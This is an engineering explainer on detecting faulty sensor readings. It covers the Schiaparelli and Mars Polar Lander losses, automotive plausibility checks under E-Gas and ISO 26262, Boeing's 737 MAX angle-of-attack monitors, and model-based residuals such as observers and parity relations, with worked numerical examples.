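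Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. They were satisfied by the contractor's description of the software and its testing. Engineers discovered the flaw only after the loss, during a test of the 2001 lander. One of them pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, let go on noticing the mistake, and was surprised when the engines later shut down anyway.

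### Schiaparelli: a limit used as a measurement

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars to prepare for a later mission. It entered the atmosphere on 19 October 2016. Its parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander swung violently as the parachute filled, and about a second after the parachute command, it was turning faster than one of its gyroscopes could measure. The gyroscope was saturated for 1 second at its limit of about 187.5° per second, according to *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018).

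The measuring unit initially reported the fault by setting a flag to show that it had reached its limit. *ExoMars 2016*, ESA's inquiry report (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), explains that while the flag was set, the guidance software calculated as if the lander were turning steadily at that limit, when it was actually swinging back and forth.

The mistake outlasted the flag because a gyroscope measures how fast something is turning, not which way it is pointing. The software finds the angle by integration, which means adding up small changes:

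new angle = old angle + rate × time step

The example below uses 0.2-second steps. The true angles are invented, but the limit, the duration and the final error match the real case. The lander exceeds the limit only during the first step, while the flag stays on for a full second.

| Time (s) | Rate used (°/s) | True angle (°) | Calculated angle (°) | Error (°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
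| 0.2 | 187.5, limit | 40 | 37.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.4 | 187.5, limit | 5 | 75 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 187.5, limit | 30 | 112.5 | 82.5 |
| 0.8 | 187.5, limit | 10 | 150 | 140 |
| 1.0 | 187.5, limit | 22.5 | 187.5 | 165 |
| 1.2 | −62.5, measured | 10 | 175 | 165 |
| 1.4 | −50, measured | 0 | 165 | 165 |

After one second the gyroscope's readings are correct again, and the calculated angle changes by the right amount at every step. But the software adds each change to the previous angle, so the error stays at 165°. By the end, the lander is hanging straight down while the software calculates that it is almost upside down. Removing the error would require a separate measurement of the angle, not more accurate gyroscope readings.

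The engineers believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds. In that time the software could have added at most 187.5° per second × 0.015 seconds, or about 2.8°. Nobody measured the duration when the project accepted the unit, or tested after delivery how the unit behaved at its limit. Tolker-Nielsen concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag.

The project also had some warning that the lander might turn this fast. Its simulations had produced rates above 150° per second, but the engineers considered the margin sufficient and did not plan for saturation. Their model left out how a parachute's area pulses when it opens at supersonic speed. When NASA's specialists simulated the same descent after the crash with a more detailed model, a significant number of runs exceeded the limit.

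The attitude error did no visible harm until the radar came on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted it to an altitude:

altitude = radar distance × cos(angle from vertical)

When a lander points straight down, the cosine of its tilt from vertical is 1, so a radar distance of 3.7 km means an altitude of 3.7 km. At a tilt of 165°, the cosine is −0.97, so the same distance gives an altitude of about −3.6 km.

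| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Parachute command |
| About 14:45:24 | Gyroscope saturates for about a second |
| 14:46:19 | Radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | After more than 5 seconds of failed consistency checks, the software uses the radar anyway |
| 14:46:49 | Parachute and rear shell separate |
| 14:46:51 | Thrusters fire |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop at about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | Lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s |

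The software was set to drop the parachute below a calculated height, and to stop the thrusters once the sum of the lander's kinetic and potential energy was low enough. A negative altitude met both conditions. On Mars, a height of −3.6 km gives a potential energy of about −13,000 joules per kilogram. Even at the lander's eventual impact speed of 150 m/s, its kinetic energy was only about 11,000 joules per kilogram, so the total was below zero. The thrusters stopped as soon as their control logic allowed, after 3 seconds instead of the planned 30. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* adds that the lander then switched on the systems meant for the ground while it was still falling.

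### What a negative altitude should have triggered

The software detected that something was wrong. It compared changes in altitude and velocity from the radar with those from the inertial unit, and the comparison failed for more than 5 seconds. But the designers had considered only radar faults, and no step checked whether the attitude was correct. They reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so after the time limit the software had to use it whether or not the comparison had passed.

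As with the Lion Air vanes, the disagreement alone was not enough to tell which source was wrong. The negative altitude was stronger evidence, because no lander above the ground can have one. A check on its sign should have blocked both the parachute release and the thruster shutdown. The next step would have been to find the cause. The radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which it could not have done if it were pointing almost straight up, so the attitude estimate was wrong and the radar distance was still usable.

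Tolker-Nielsen recommended checking the altitude for negative values and sudden changes, and checking the attitude too. An altitude can't go from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second.

After rejecting the faulty altitude, the software would still have needed another way to calculate the lander's height and attitude, because the lander had to slow down with its thrusters before reaching the ground. A rough altitude was easy to obtain because the lander hung within about 3° of vertical after the first violent swings. Assuming that it pointed straight down would have caused an error of only about 5 metres at 3.7 km over level ground. Steering with the thrusters required a better attitude estimate, and the inquiry board believed that the radar could have supplied the two angles relative to vertical. The board thought a safe landing might still have been possible with suitable backup modes.

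### Comparing the three losses

| Spacecraft | What the software received | How the software used it | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | diagnostic pattern | as the rocket's attitude | Is this flight data? |
| Mars Polar Lander (probable) | contact signal from unfolding legs | as touchdown, a minute later | Did the signal come after shutdown was enabled? |
| Schiaparelli | gyroscope's limit, with a flag | as the actual rate of turn | Are the resulting attitude and altitude possible? |

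Ariane 5's main computer read diagnostic data as flight data. Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensor responded to a real leg movement, but one that happened before landing. Schiaparelli's software treated the gyroscope's maximum reading as the actual rotation rate. Checking whether each incoming value was within its normal range would not have reliably caught any of these errors. A diagnostic pattern can look like a plausible angle, a touchdown sensor has only two possible values, and Schiaparelli's gyroscope could legitimately report 187.5° per second. Schiaparelli's software produced an impossible altitude only after it combined the attitude with the radar distance.

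More sensors would not have prevented these losses. Ariane 5 was lost despite having a spare inertial unit. On Mars Polar Lander, extra sensors increased the risk because any one of them could stop the engines. If each leg independently had a 50% chance of storing a false touchdown, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Schiaparelli had only one inertial unit, after a lack of money led the project to drop redundant electronics, but a second unit of the same type would have reached its measurement limit during the same swing.

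The losses also show why a substitute value that is safe in one program can be dangerous in another. Capping the oversized number on Ariane 5 would have been harmless because nothing used the result after lift-off. Schiaparelli's software did much the same with its rate of turn, but every later estimate of attitude and altitude depended on that number. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Mission Lesson Learnt* warns of the "dramatic consequence of any prolonged gyro saturation" in a design that combines such estimates with radar measurements. Before choosing a substitute value, an engineer therefore has to trace which later calculations will use it and how long its effect will last.

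## Plausibility checks in cars and aircraft

A plausibility check compares a sensor reading with what is physically possible or expected, so it doesn't need a second identical sensor. The test for negative altitudes that Schiaparelli's software lacked is one example. Carmakers use these checks widely because extra sensors add to the cost of each vehicle. Boeing has recently added some to the 737, which has only two angle-of-attack vanes and so can't identify a faulty one by majority vote.

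### Four kinds of check

The table applies four kinds of check to the thermometer in a car engine's coolant. The limits are illustrative.

| Check | Rule | Reading that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | between −40 and 140 °C | 200 °C |
| Rate of change | at most 2 °C per second | 40 °C, then 85 °C a tenth of a second later |
| Related signals | within 15 °C of the outside-air sensor after a night parked | 60 °C when the air sensor shows 10 °C |
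| Current situation | at least 70 °C after 20 minutes of driving | 30 °C |

Range checks are the simplest plausibility checks. In a diagnostic document for a truck engine, Cummins (2020) gives the valid voltages for a throttle-position signal as 0.2 to 4.8 V. If the signal stays outside those limits for about a second, the software records a circuit fault. Engineers leave the ends of the 5-volt scale unused because a broken or shorted wire usually pulls the voltage to one end. A defect that might otherwise look like a closed or fully open throttle then produces a voltage outside the valid range.

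A thermometer stuck at 85 °C is harder to catch. Its reading is within range, never changes too fast, and is normal for a warm engine. The fault shows up only when the reading is compared with the outside air temperature after a cold night, so it can stay hidden until the next morning. A failed check may also lead to the wrong part being blamed. If the reading is still 30 °C after the engine has run for 20 minutes, the thermometer may be fine and a cooling valve may be stuck open.

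The harder kind of test is called a rationality diagnostic in American emissions rules. It uses other information available to the engine computer to check that a signal within its normal range is accurate. Regulators wanted this because a slightly wrong sensor can raise a car's emissions without the driver noticing. Where feasible, the test must catch both wrongly high and wrongly low readings. The California Air Resources Board sets separate monitoring requirements for each system, including exhaust gas recirculation, catalysts, exhaust sensors and engine cooling.

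### An accelerator pedal with two tracks

Most modern cars have no cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle. The pedal has two position sensors, known as tracks, and the engine computer converts their voltages into a pedal position. Suppose p is 0 when the pedal is released and 1 when it is on the floor:

track 1 voltage = 0.8 + 3.2p

track 2 voltage = 0.4 + 1.6p

The computer converts each voltage to a pedal position and accepts the pair if the two positions are within 5 percentage points of each other. The next table shows an example with the pedal pressed a quarter of the way down.

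| Condition | Track 1 | Track 2 | Calculated positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tracks healthy | 1.6 V | 0.8 V | 25%, 25% | accepted |
| Track 1 reads 0.8 V too high | 2.4 V | 0.8 V | 50%, 25% | rejected |
| Tracks shorted together | 1.2 V | 1.2 V | 12.5%, 50% | rejected |
| Both voltages 10% too high | 1.76 V | 0.88 V | 30%, 30% | wrongly accepted |

The tracks have different slopes so that comparing them reveals a short circuit between them. If both wires carry the same voltage V, the calculated positions differ by V/3.2. The lowest voltage that is valid on both tracks is 0.8 V, so the difference is at least 25 points. If the slopes were identical, shorted tracks would always agree. The short might do no harm at first, but any later fault would move both readings together, and the comparison would not detect it.

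The bottom row shows a common-cause failure, such as a voltage rise in a shared power supply. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's guide to safety monitoring in vehicles, recommends separate wiring and power supplies as well as different curves. Opposite slopes also help. Cummins's throttle signal, for example, falls as the throttle opens. If track 2 fell from 4.0 V to 0.8 V over the pedal's travel, the same 10% rise would give positions of 30% and 15%, and the computer would reject them.

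Two separate faults can still preserve the expected relation by chance. This possibility became a public controversy in the United States after reports of Toyota cars accelerating unexpectedly. University researchers showed that a pair of faults in the pedal circuit could open the throttle without setting a fault code. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* examined postulated pedal and throttle faults and the system's protections against them. In 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation reported that NASA had found no evidence that faulty electronics caused large unintended accelerations. The investigators judged how common electronic faults were partly from complaints and warranty repairs, which are weaker evidence about faults that leave no code.

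The mechanical causes they identified were sticking pedals and pedals trapped in the pressed position. In those cases both sensor tracks correctly show a pressed pedal, so comparing them doesn't help. The computer can instead check the pedal reading against what else the driver is doing, and cut engine power if the driver is also braking hard. The department said its road safety agency was considering a rule requiring this kind of brake override.

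### From a suspected fault to limited power

A single failed comparison is weak evidence of a defect, since electrical noise can disturb one reading. *EGAS Architecture Concept* has design guidelines that distinguish an "assumed defect" from a "confirmed defect", with a suitable reaction for each. Engineers call the waiting period between the two stages debouncing.

Suppose the computer reads the pedal every 10 milliseconds and confirms a fault after 20 failed comparisons in a row, which takes 0.2 seconds. If track 1 jumps to 50% while track 2 stays at 25%, the computer can use the lower position while it waits. After confirming the fault, it turns on a warning lamp and limits the engine to, say, 30% of full power, so the driver can still reach the side of the road or a garage. If both tracks fail, the engine only idles. The guidelines permit stopping the engine only when no other controllable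 reaction is available, and they rule out sudden jumps when the system returns to normal.

When the two tracks of an accelerator pedal sensor disagree, choosing the lower position guards against the more dangerous error, though it doesn't show which track is right. A car that accelerates by itself can kill someone, while one that is slow to accelerate usually causes only inconvenience. Angle-of-attack errors can be dangerous in either direction. The Perpignan crash followed readings that were too low, and the Qantas 72 dives followed readings that were too high.

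### The three levels of E-Gas

The guidelines come from E-Gas, a monitoring concept for engines with electronic pedals. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler compared their monitoring systems, found them nearly the same and agreed on a standard version with three levels.

| Level | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | run the engine and diagnose its inputs and outputs | convert a 25% pedal position into 80 newton-metres of torque |
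| 2 | check level 1 | calculate an upper limit of 100 newton-metres and react if the actual torque stays above it |
| 3 | check the computer itself | send test questions and cut the power stage if the answers are wrong or late |

Torque is the turning force the engine delivers. The figures are again invented. If a software error made level 1 demand 180 newton-metres at the same pedal position, level 2 would detect the excess. If the processor were too damaged to run level 2 correctly, its answers to level 3 should be wrong. A separate monitoring chip sends the questions and can independently shut off the power stage. Texas Instruments, which makes processors for such systems, also places level 3 in an external device.

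E-Gas requires independent development of levels 1 and 2 so that one mistake does not affect both. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate teams may still make the same mistakes. The E-Gas design also reduces that risk by giving level 2 an easier problem. Level 2 only checks that the torque is not dangerously high, rather than repeating the full engine calculation. The guidelines also call for monitoring functions that are simple and robust.

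However, level 2 cannot detect a wrong pedal position if it calculates its limit from the same wrong number. A false reading of 80% raises both the torque and the limit. This is why the safety requirements in *E-GAS Monitoring Concept 의 ISO 26262*, a summary by the Korean blogger 멘토_ (2022), begin with plausibility checks on the pedal and the throttle valve.

### What ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262 is the international standard for preventing hazards from malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles. Engineers start from hazards rather than components, and rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for the driver to keep control (C1 to C3). The sum of the three numbers determines the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A total of 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C, and 10 is D,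 the strictest. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

A hazard rated S3, E4 and C1 is ASIL B. In 멘토_'s summary, the E-Gas document assigns that level to unintended acceleration, but only quality management to a lack of acceleration, unintended deceleration and a lack of deceleration. These ratings justify the pedal computer's use of the lower position. Faulty readings are more dangerous in steering. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) analyses a power-steering unit whose position sensors can either shut down or drift. If the controller acts on wrong sensor data, the car can steer itself, leaving the driver without control.

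The standard also sets targets for how much of the hardware's failure rate the safety mechanisms must cover. Diagnostic coverage is the percentage of a part's failure rate that those mechanisms detect or control. If a pedal sensor has 200 dangerous failures per billion hours and its checks cover 99% of them, two per billion hours remain. The targets for a whole system are as follows.

| Level | Failure rate not left as single dangerous faults | Failure rate not left as hidden faults | Target for dangerous random failures per hour |
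|---|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 1 in 10 million |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 1 in 10 million |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 1 in 100 million |

The column on hidden faults covers defects such as a broken monitor, which does no harm until the part it monitors also fails. E-Gas tests the shut-off paths during every driving cycle to find such faults.

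A check must also act in time. The standard defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. Detection and reaction together have to fit within it:

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

If the interval for the pedal is 0.5 seconds and the throttle takes 0.1 seconds to close, the computer has less than 0.4 seconds to detect and confirm the fault. A 0.2-second confirmation delay is acceptable, but the one-second range check on Cummins's throttle signal would be too slow as the only protection.

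*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm, 2018), a study for the US government, applies these steps to electronic throttles in diesel vehicles and derives five safety goals and 204 system safety requirements.

### Message counters and checksums

A correct reading can still be corrupted or delayed on its way between a car's computers. One E-Gas guideline makes the sender responsible for the content of a message and the receiver responsible for checking the transmission path and whether the message is current. Designers usually add a counter and a checksum to the message for these checks.

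The sender raises the counter by one for each message and restarts from zero after the maximum. If the receiver gets counter values of 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7, the sender has stopped producing new messages and an old one is repeating. A jump from 7 to 10 means two messages are missing. The checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the rest of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. An 8-bit checksum has 256 possible values, so a randomly scrambled message has roughly a 1 in 256 chance of passing. Including a hidden identifier in the calculation also lets the receiver reject a valid message that was meant for another purpose.

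These protections cover the delivery of a reading, not its accuracy. If a speed sensor sticks at 82 km/h, the computer attached to it will keep sending 82 with a new counter value and a correct checksum each time. Only a plausibility check on the speed can expose the fault.

### Sensors that mislead without failing

Automated driving exposed a gap in ISO 26262, because a sensor can give a wrong reading without malfunctioning. A camera facing a low sun may miss a pedestrian, and a radar may register a reflection as a car. Even 100% diagnostic coverage would not catch these errors, because it counts only component failures.

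ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse when nothing is broken. ISO published an early version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Under the standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare or a metal bridge, and sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They fix or restrict the known hazardous scenarios and use further testing to look for unknown ones. Schiaparelli's gyroscope was a similar case, since it was working as designed when it reached its measurement limit.

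Plausibility checks are still useful here, but they have to test the sensor's interpretation of the scene. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) surveys earlier work that uses them to detect "ghost vehicles" at various stages of combining sensor data. It also discusses pairing a main system with a different, independent monitor that judges whether the planned path is safe, instead of having three similar systems vote. A vote could fail because three similar radars might all report the same ghost vehicle.

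### Boeing's angle-of-attack monitors

After the two 737 MAX accidents, Boeing set out to redesign the angle-of-attack system. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (June 2026) describes an enhanced version that uses the aircraft's current situation to judge whether each vane is working. The air data system's software has five monitors, and Boeing disclosed three of them.

| Situation | Expected or suspicious behaviour |
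|---|---|
| Takeoff | as the nose rises, a healthy vane briefly turns to a high angle |
| After takeoff | once the aircraft is fast enough, a healthy vane settles near zero |
| Bird strike | a damaged vane may turn to a very high angle and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice |

A vane that stays still at takeoff may be stuck, even if its reading is normal. The post-takeoff monitor looks well suited to catching a constant offset like the one in Lion Air's left vane. At a speed where both vanes should read near zero, the high reading would identify the faulty side. The bird-strike monitor checks both the angle and the heater current, because a high angle alone could mean a real stall, while a high angle with no heater current suggests damage.

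When a monitor finds a fault, the software either stops the reading from reaching other systems or replaces it with a default value. An "AOA FAIL" alert tells the pilots whether the left or right vane is faulty, so they don't have to work through an extensive checklist. Boeing also added a switch that lets the crew turn off the stick shaker, a stall warning that loudly vibrates the control column, if a fault gets past the monitors. Canada's regulator had demanded the switch because a false warning made it harder for pilots to fly safely.

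Test pilots inserted simulated faults during flights, and Boeing reports that the monitors caught them. Boeing engineers also searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and the previous generation of 737s. Jonathan Morrow, one of the engineers, said the new monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This is good evidence about familiar faults, but Boeing doesn't give the number of failures or say whether the engineers used the same records to design the monitors. If they did, a perfect record is less surprising. The number of failures matters because a system that misses a fraction m of all failures has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching n in a row. A perfect record on 60 failures would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with missing about one in 20.

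The FAA certified the 737-10, the first model with the system, on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). The approval started two legal deadlines. Under the plan in FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), any 737 MAX that receives its first airworthiness certificate more than one year after the approval must have a design that includes the system or an equivalent. After three years, in October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without it. The law makes Boeing, as the type certificate holder, pay for the changes (FAA, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*).

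Canada and Europe had not finished their own reviews by 2 December 2026. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) quoted Transport Canada as expecting to complete the remaining work in early 2027. European regulators were also in the final stages of their review.

### False alarms and confirmation delays

Boeing did not publish a false-alarm rate for its monitors. That number matters because real sensor faults are rare, so even a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a sensor fails on one trip in 100,000, and a check catches every failure but also rejects a healthy sensor on 0.1% of trips. In 100,000 trips there will be one real alarm and about 100 false ones. In general, if p is the probability of a fault, d the share of faults that the check detects and f its false-alarm rate:

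share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| False-alarm rate per trip | False alarms per 100,000 trips | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1 | 91% |

The check in the example already catches every fault, so only fewer false alarms or more frequent faults would raise the share of alarms that are real. Whether a 1% share is acceptable depends on what the system does when an alarm occurs. Briefly using the lower of two pedal positions does almost no harm, but cutting engine power on a motorway 100 times for each real fault could cause more accidents than it prevents. Drivers and pilots also learn to ignore warnings that are usually false.

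Confirmation delays reduce false alarms by requiring the evidence to persist. Cummins's software turns on the warning lamp only after the throttle check has failed on two trips. If false alarms on different trips were independent, a rate of 0.1% would fall to 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. The 100 false alarms per 100,000 trips would fall to 0.1, and about 91% of alarms would be real. But false alarms often have a repeating cause, such as a steep hill on the driver's way to work. If half of them recurred on the next trip, about 50 of the 100 would remain.

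Waiting longer to confirm a fault delays the response to a real one. If a faulty pedal signal accelerates a car at 3 metres per second squared, the car gains about 2 km/h if the computer takes 0.2 seconds to react, and about 11 km/h if it takes a full second. Waiting for a second trip to confirm a fault is reasonable for an emissions fault but not for a faulty pedal signal.

Faults that come and go can also be missed. A rule that needs five bad readings in a row will never confirm a fault that alternates between two bad readings and two good ones. On Qantas 72, a timing rule that worked for continuous errors failed on short spikes. One remedy is to keep a score that rises by 2 for each bad reading and falls by 1 for each good one, and to confirm the fault when the score reaches 10. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, this method confirms a continuous fault after 50 milliseconds and the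 alternating one after 140.

A useful delay must outlast ordinary disturbances but leave enough time to react. With under 0.4 seconds available for the pedal, a delay can work if electrical noise normally lasts 0.05 seconds. If the noise could last a full second, no delay would be suitable, and the engineer would need less noisy wiring, another independent signal, or a response mild enough to start at the first suspect reading and easy to reverse if that reading turns out to be correct.

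## Checking a sensor against a model of the system

Plausibility limits have to cover every normal situation, so a wrong reading can fall within them. A computer can apply a tighter test if it calculates what a sensor should show at that moment, using other measurements and a mathematical model of the system. Engineers call this analytical redundancy, because a calculation does the job of an extra sensor. It has four steps:

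1. Predict the reading from the model and the other inputs.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual.
3. Compare the residual with a threshold that allows for noise and small errors in the model.
4. If the residual is too large, work out which part is faulty, usually from the pattern of several residuals.

### Calculating the angle of attack

An aircraft's pitch is the angle of its nose above the horizon, and its flight-path angle is the angle at which it climbs. In still air with the wings level, the two give a good approximation of the angle of attack:

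angle of attack ≈ pitch − flight-path angle

If the nose is 5° up and the aircraft climbs at 2°, the vane should read about 3°. A reading of 24° leaves a residual of 21°, far above a threshold of, say, 5°. If the vane on the other side reads 3°, you can also tell from the calculation which vane is wrong, which you can't do by comparing the two readings alone. Gyroscopes and accelerometers inside the fuselage can provide the pitch and flight path, so ice on the vanes doesn't affect the expected value.

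The approximation gets worse when the aircraft banks. It also gets worse when the air moves, because inertial sensors measure the aircraft's path relative to the ground, while the angle of attack depends on its path through the air. The table assumes an airspeed of 80 m/s and the same measured angles of 5° and 2°.

| Situation | Actual angle of attack | Residual with a healthy vane |
|---|---|---|
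| Still air, wings level | 3.0° | 0° |
| 30° bank | 3.5° | 0.5° |
| 30 m/s headwind | 3.7° | 0.7° |
| Air rising at 5 m/s | 6.6° | 3.6° |

A fuller formula can correct for bank, and for wind if the aircraft has a good estimate of it. Gusts are harder to correct for, so the threshold has to be wide enough to allow for them. A 5° threshold is wide enough, but it may miss a vane that is 3° off.

### Observers

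In the MIT doctoral thesis *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, Beard (1971) looked for ways a control system could reorganise itself after a failure instead of relying on idle spare parts. The system first had to locate the failure. Beard's solution was a "detection filter", which runs a model alongside the real system and calculates the readings the sensors would give if nothing had failed.

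The filter is a special type of observer, a program that estimates the internal state of a system from its inputs and sensor readings. In discrete time steps, a linear model of the system is:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

- k is the number of the time step.
- x is the state, a list of quantities such as position and speed.
- u is the list of known inputs, such as control commands.
- y is the list of sensor readings.
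- A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs change it, and C how the readings depend on it.

The observer keeps an estimate of the state, x̂, and corrects it with the residual r:

r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k)

The gain L determines how strongly each residual corrects the estimate. Subtracting the observer's equation from the model's shows that, without faults or noise, the estimation error e = x − x̂ follows e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k). The engineer chooses L so that this error decays to zero.

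If a model tracks a car's speed in one-second steps and uses the accelerometer reading as the input u, then A, B and C can all equal 1. If L is 0.5, an initial error of 4 m/s shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5 m/s.

*A Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980), another MIT thesis, uses speed and acceleration to compare an observer with two simpler ways of forming a residual. One predicts each speed from the previous speed reading plus the measured acceleration. The other takes a single speed reading at the start and then only adds up accelerations. The table shows all three residuals for a car at a steady 20 m/s whose speed sensor suddenly starts reading 5 m/s too high.

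| Seconds after the fault | Prediction from previous reading | Prediction from accelerations only | Observer, L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 m/s | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.63 |

The first method shows the fault for only one second, because after that both speed readings contain the same error and it cancels out. Adding up accelerations keeps the fault visible, but small accelerometer errors also add up, so the computer has to restart the calculation from time to time. With the observer, each correction moves the estimate closer to the false 25 m/s, so the residual shrinks. An alarm based on the residual has to respond within the first few seconds and stay on afterwards.

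With several sensors, the residual is a list of numbers, and its direction can help identify the fault. In ordinary state estimation, engineers try to suppress errors, but Beard wanted to make them easy to recognise. He chose the gain so that a particular failed actuator would always produce residuals in the same proportions, such as (2, 1), (4, 2) or (−6, −3), however the failure varied over time. A faulty sensor produces a less specific pattern, because its residuals can generally vary in direction within a plane.

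### Parity relations

A parity relation is a combination of readings that should equal zero when every part works. Chow calls it direct redundancy when the readings come from the same moment and temporal redundancy when they come from different moments. Checking a speed reading against the prediction from the previous one uses a temporal parity relation.

Direct parity relations can compare sensors of different types. Suppose a car is in a gear in which 1,000 engine revolutions per minute (rpm) correspond to 30 km/h. It has a wheel-speed sensor, a satellite-navigation (GPS) receiver and an engine-speed sensor, which give three residuals:

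r₁ = wheel speed − GPS speed

r₂ = GPS speed − 0.03 × engine rpm

r₃ = 0.03 × engine rpm − wheel speed

| Fault at 60 km/h | Wheel | GPS | Engine | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel sensor too high | 70 | 60 | 2,000 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| GPS too high | 60 | 70 | 2,000 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Engine sensor too high | 60 | 60 | 2,500 | 0 | −15 | 15 |

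Each single fault leaves exactly one residual at zero, and the sensor missing from that residual is the faulty one. This works only if every sensor appears in at least one relation and is absent from at least one other. The three residuals always add up to zero, so the third adds no information. As Chow notes, a slightly different logic needs only two relations. With r₁ and r₂ alone, a wheel fault changes only r₁, an engine fault changes only r₂, and a GPS fault changes both.

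The pattern of residuals identifies the faulty sensor only if the relations hold. If the wheels spin on ice, the wheel sensor may correctly read 70 km/h while the engine turns at 2,333 rpm and the car moves at 60 km/h. The residuals are then 10, −10 and 0, the same as if the GPS read 10 km/h too low. The computer would reject the only sensor that measures the car's speed over the ground.

Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984) pointed out in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* that fault detection depends heavily on how reliable the redundancy relations are when the model is uncertain. Chow's thesis had recommended using the relations that engineers know best. For example, acceleration is the rate of change of velocity by definition, but the link between an aircraft's speed and the aerodynamic forces on it comes from measurements and can be quite inaccurate.

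Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, turned this advice into a minimax problem, in which the best option is the one with the smallest worst-case error. A relation that is always within 1° would be better than one that is usually within 0.2° but sometimes off by 4°. Rolf Isermann's 1984 survey covered model-based fault detection in industrial processes.

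### Thresholds and slow drift

Even with a perfect model, sensor noise keeps the residual from being exactly zero. Suppose the noise in an angle-of-attack residual is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1°, and the computer checks ten independent readings a second.

| Threshold | False alarms | Average time to detect a steady 2° error |
|---|---|---|
| 3° | 97 an hour | 0.6 seconds |
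| 4° | 2.3 an hour | 4.4 seconds |
| 5° | 1 in 48 hours | 74 seconds |

Averaging several residuals improves this trade-off. The average of 25 has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2°, so a threshold of 1° is as far above the noise as 5° was for single readings. A steady 2° error would almost certainly exceed it within 2.5 seconds. However, averaging dilutes short spikes. A single residual of 20° would raise the average by only 0.8°.

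A slow drift calls for a test that accumulates evidence. One version, the cumulative sum, keeps a score S:

S(k) = the larger of 0 and S(k−1) + r(k) − d

The allowance d stops small residuals from adding up. Suppose a vane drifts upward by 0.1° a second, the computer updates the score once a second with an averaged residual, d is 0.5°, and the alarm sounds when the score exceeds 5. Leaving out the remaining noise gives:

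| Time (s) | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5° | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6° | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0° | 1.5 |
| 14 | 1.4° | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5° | 5.5, alarm |

The test detects the drift after 15 seconds, when the vane is 1.5° off. A plain 5° threshold would take about 50 seconds. A second score with the sign reversed detects downward drift.

Accumulation also magnifies model errors. The headwind in the earlier table gives a healthy vane a steady residual of 0.7°, which would set off the alarm in less than half a minute. The allowance must therefore exceed any lasting model error, but a permanent fault smaller than the allowance may never set off the alarm.

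Other tests also estimate when a fault began. *A dual-mode generalized likelihood ratio approach to self-reorganizing digital flight control system* applies one to the F-8, a jet aircraft. The computer monitors the output of a Kalman filter, an observer that sets its gain according to the expected noise. It then searches for the time at which a sudden failure would best explain that output. Knowing this time helps the system recover because it can give more weight to new data.

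### Faults that residuals cannot reveal

Some faults produce readings that fit the model, so the check misses them. If the car's speed sensor already reads 5 m/s too high when the observer starts, and the observer takes its first estimate from that sensor, every later change in speed still matches the accelerometer and the residual stays at zero for the whole trip. Detecting the error requires a separate measurement of speed, such as GPS. The angle-of-attack calculation can detect a vane that was out of calibration before take-off because it predicts the angle itself, not just changes in it.

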